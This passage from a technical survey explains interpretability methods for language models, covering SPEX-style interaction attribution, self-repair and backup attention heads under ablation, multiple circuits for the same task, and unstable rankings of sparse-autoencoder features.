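SPEX hides many different combinations of inputs and records the model's output for each. It chooses the combinations with an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering a message from a noisy signal. In SPEX, the message is the set of important interactions, which a decoding algorithm recovers from the recorded outputs. The result is a compact formula that predicts the output for any combination of hidden inputs. An analyst can use it to calculate Shapley values and interaction indices without running the model again.

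On long inputs, these formulas were up to 20% better at predicting the model's outputs than methods that score each input separately. In a 128-sentence example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, the dog and the ball had a positive interaction. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

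SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold. It builds on the finding that strong interactions usually come with strong interactions among subsets of the same inputs. If three words interact, for example, pairs of those words usually do too. Boosted trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on a sample of masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. In tests with up to 512 words per input, the trees imitated the model about 15% to 25% more accurately than a weighted sum of single words did. About 200 terms were enough to preserve that accuracy.

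Thies and colleagues improved the step that extracts interactions from the trees. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier method, KernelSHAP-IQ, in tests on 54 datasets, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs. ProxySHAP can also estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. This correction improved estimates for pairs of inputs in small problems, but often made estimates worse with many inputs or larger interactions. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

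*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) points to another shortcut, the sparse Möbius transform, whose complexity grows as $nK\log n$ for $n$ inputs when only $K$ interactions matter. Kang and colleagues report that this algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies small irregularities in the model's output, so they chose a different transform.

All these methods depend on how the model responds to heavily masked inputs, and random masking can hide redundancy. If a fact appears ten times and each input has an even chance of being masked, all ten copies are masked together in only one of every 1,024 prompts. At least one copy almost always remains, so a formula could predict the model's output very well and still leave the fact out. Masking more of the input, or masking suspected copies together, would help.

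Checking the interactions against human judgment is also difficult. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets, and that the human annotations were plain lists. Such a list can show that three sentences matter, but not whether the model needs all three or could use any one of them. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that people find interactions hard to read.

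### Which report suits which question

In the three-input model, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ contributes 0.6, and $x_3$ adds 0.4. One sentence is enough to describe a model this small, but with larger inputs we usually have to choose what to report.

| Question | Suitable report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How much did this fact or document contribute? | Group score | Someone must choose the groups |
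| What evidence was enough for this output? | Sufficient subsets | A disjoint list may omit alternatives |
| Are two inputs redundant, or does the model need both? | The four outputs and their second difference | Other inputs can hide the effect |
| Which combinations matter in a long prompt? | Interactions from SPEX, ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP | Thousands of model runs, and heavily repeated facts may not appear |
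| Which inputs matter to models of this kind? | Average over retrained models, with ties | It may not describe any single model |
| What does the deployed model rely on? | That model's own scores, with any redundant groups marked | The order may change after retraining |

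## Redundancy among a model's internal parts

Most of the methods so far change a model's inputs and record its outputs. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also switch off parts of the model. Redundancy makes these experiments hard to interpret too, because the parts of a language model can substitute for one another much as words can. But researchers can sometimes use them to distinguish mechanisms that look the same from inputs and outputs alone.

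Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, and the model converts the final sum into a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. A part's direct effect is what it adds straight to the logit. Researchers measure its total effect by ablating the part, or switching it off, and letting all the later parts respond. The total effect is therefore a leave-one-out score. Like masking, ablation needs a replacement value, which may be zero, the part's average output or its output on another text.

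### Self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Three heads, the name movers, copy that name to the output. When the researchers switched off all three, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, copied the name instead.

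McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They switched off whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. For the middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

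Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, using

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later computation has made up the other 0.3. This effect, called self-repair, appeared for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but its size varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes even raised the logit. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalization, a step that divides the running sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left, even if no other part replaces the head's contribution.

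Heads that normally suppress the answer also contribute to self-repair. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads in GPT-2 small suppress names that the model already favors. When the name-mover heads are turned off, these two have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the causes of self-repair in the larger GPT-2 XL. With ten heads turned off, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which a backup response from other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51. Compensation also occurred when the model's numbers were stored at lower precision, so it isn't limited to ablation.

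But a low leave-one-out score doesn't always mean self-repair. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads that favor prior knowledge over what the picture shows, in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when 21 heads were turned off together did not change when any one of them was turned off alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Yet removing single heads still weakened the original answer, so each head seems to contribute part of the effect rather than duplicate the others.

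### Backups or counterweights

A backup head may do little until the main heads are gone, so in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove the main heads before looking for backups. They score each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are off. Similarly, "dull" in the film review matters much more after "tedious" is deleted.

In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup name mover outscored a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. With the best score computed from the intact model, this happened only 66.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues also prove that such scores must sometimes fail, because a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical until the main heads are removed. The real backups were already partly active, contributing 0.57 to the gap between the two names before the removal and 1.68 after it.

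The method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the method identified the backups no better than chance. It also performed worse outside this task. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts respond all the time to the part that researchers remove, so ablation reveals this response rather than switching on a backup. They tested the idea on four models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to its value for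 the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$), instead of switching the neurons off.

A part that switches on only after a loss should contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. A part that always responds should follow a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is its contribution to the verdict, "own" is what it contributes at the midpoint, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them it was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fit the same pattern.

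These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but a backup that takes over gradually would produce the same line. The experiments also covered mainly one task, and the researchers chose units whose output visibly promotes or suppresses words about truth. Either way, the removed part's leave-one-out score understates what that part does in the intact model.

### More than one circuit for the same task

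A circuit is a set of internal parts, and the connections between them, thought to carry out a task. The usual test is to switch off the rest of the model and see whether the circuit can still do the task. Circuits are therefore similar to sufficient input subsets, and finding one circuit doesn't rule out others for the same task.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that reproduced 87% of the full model's logit gap, but they pointed out that a circuit could pass this test while leaving out an identical copy of itself, if either copy alone were enough to produce the output. They therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. This second test showed that the circuit was incomplete. For the worst sets of heads they could find, the two logit gaps differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original gap of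 3.56.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 85 circuits in the network that each did the task perfectly, and an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

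They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps when altered. Both algorithms fit the network, in 159 ways altogether. In their wider experiments, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but it fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Large language models learn many tasks, so these counts may not apply to them.

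Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 by penalizing each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two circuits for the indirect-object task were each 100% accurate on its own. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Twenty such circuits had 11 connections in common.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active during normal operation, rather than backups. But when they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the two circuits were independent alternatives, the second should have kept the model working. The low accuracy is partly by design, because the search rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task.

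Their smallest circuit has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. The head has the same number, 10.7, as one that Wang and colleagues found lowers the score of the right name. Nothing in the circuit controls where this head attends, so it probably attends to every word equally. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" more, and the circuit would choose "Mary". If so, the circuit works in isolation by a shortcut that reveals little about how the full model does the task.

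In the full model, removing any one of these three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. All three would therefore have looked unimportant by their leave-one-out scores.

Two other papers disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input texts given to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

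Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Setting 12 neurons to the values they have when the question is only who the main character is changed the answer to Simba. Across all questions of this kind, this method flipped 28 of 32 answers, while doing the same to random neurons flipped none.

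Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 flipped answers, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the flip. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although he chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the data. The result shows that the subsets that flip an answer are not unique, but it doesn't show that they are redundant, because changing either one was enough to flip the answer. If they were backups for each other, changing only one would have left the answer intact.

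### Rankings of learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity, describes that activity as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a large set. To find out what a feature means, researchers have one language model write an explanation based on texts that activate it, and another score how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity. They then often pick the highest-scoring features for closer study.

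van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that these lists depend heavily on which texts happen to be in the sample. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and repeated the scoring with new random draws from the same corpus. With three of four scoring methods, the top-ten and top-twenty lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists, or less. Two random lists of ten out of 250 share 0.4 features on average. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so someone who checked only those would not notice the problem.

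Rewording the explanations had little effect on most of the rankings. For two scoring methods on Apertus-8B, the top-ten lists before and after rewording shared most of their features.

The model and its features stayed the same here, so the instability came from the measurement. Input rankings, by contrast, can change between training runs because the model changes. Averaging over many draws should help if some features are easier to explain than others, but if most are about equally easy, their order will remain arbitrary. The scores measure how well an explanation fits a feature, not how much the model relies on it.

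### What internal evidence adds

When two inputs always match, a simple model's weights can still show which one it uses, because an input with a weight of zero has no influence. For larger models, this takes experiments, and McGrath and colleagues give a minimal example. Suppose the output is $x + f$, where $x$ comes from one part and $f$ from a later one. The later part might cancel the first, with $f = -x$, or it might stay at zero and supply the missing amount only when the first part fails. Removing the first part leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but measuring $f$ before and after the removal distinguishes them.

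Both patterns appeared in the Chinchilla model. When earlier layers were switched off, much of the compensation came from later attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

Internal experiments can also show what kind of information a part carries. On multiple-choice questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, and the right answer's lead shrank by 27%. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The 12 neurons seem to supply a steady signal that the model needs whatever the question, rather than facts about capitals, because giving them their values from *other* capital questions changed almost nothing. In the *Lion King* experiment, values from unrelated questions did disrupt the answer. Setting neurons to zero had not revealed this difference between the two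 groups.

Knowing the mechanism can help predict failures on new inputs. Wang and colleagues knew that their circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of the wrong name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these passages without the circuit, but even an incomplete circuit gave them a specific reason to try repeating both names.
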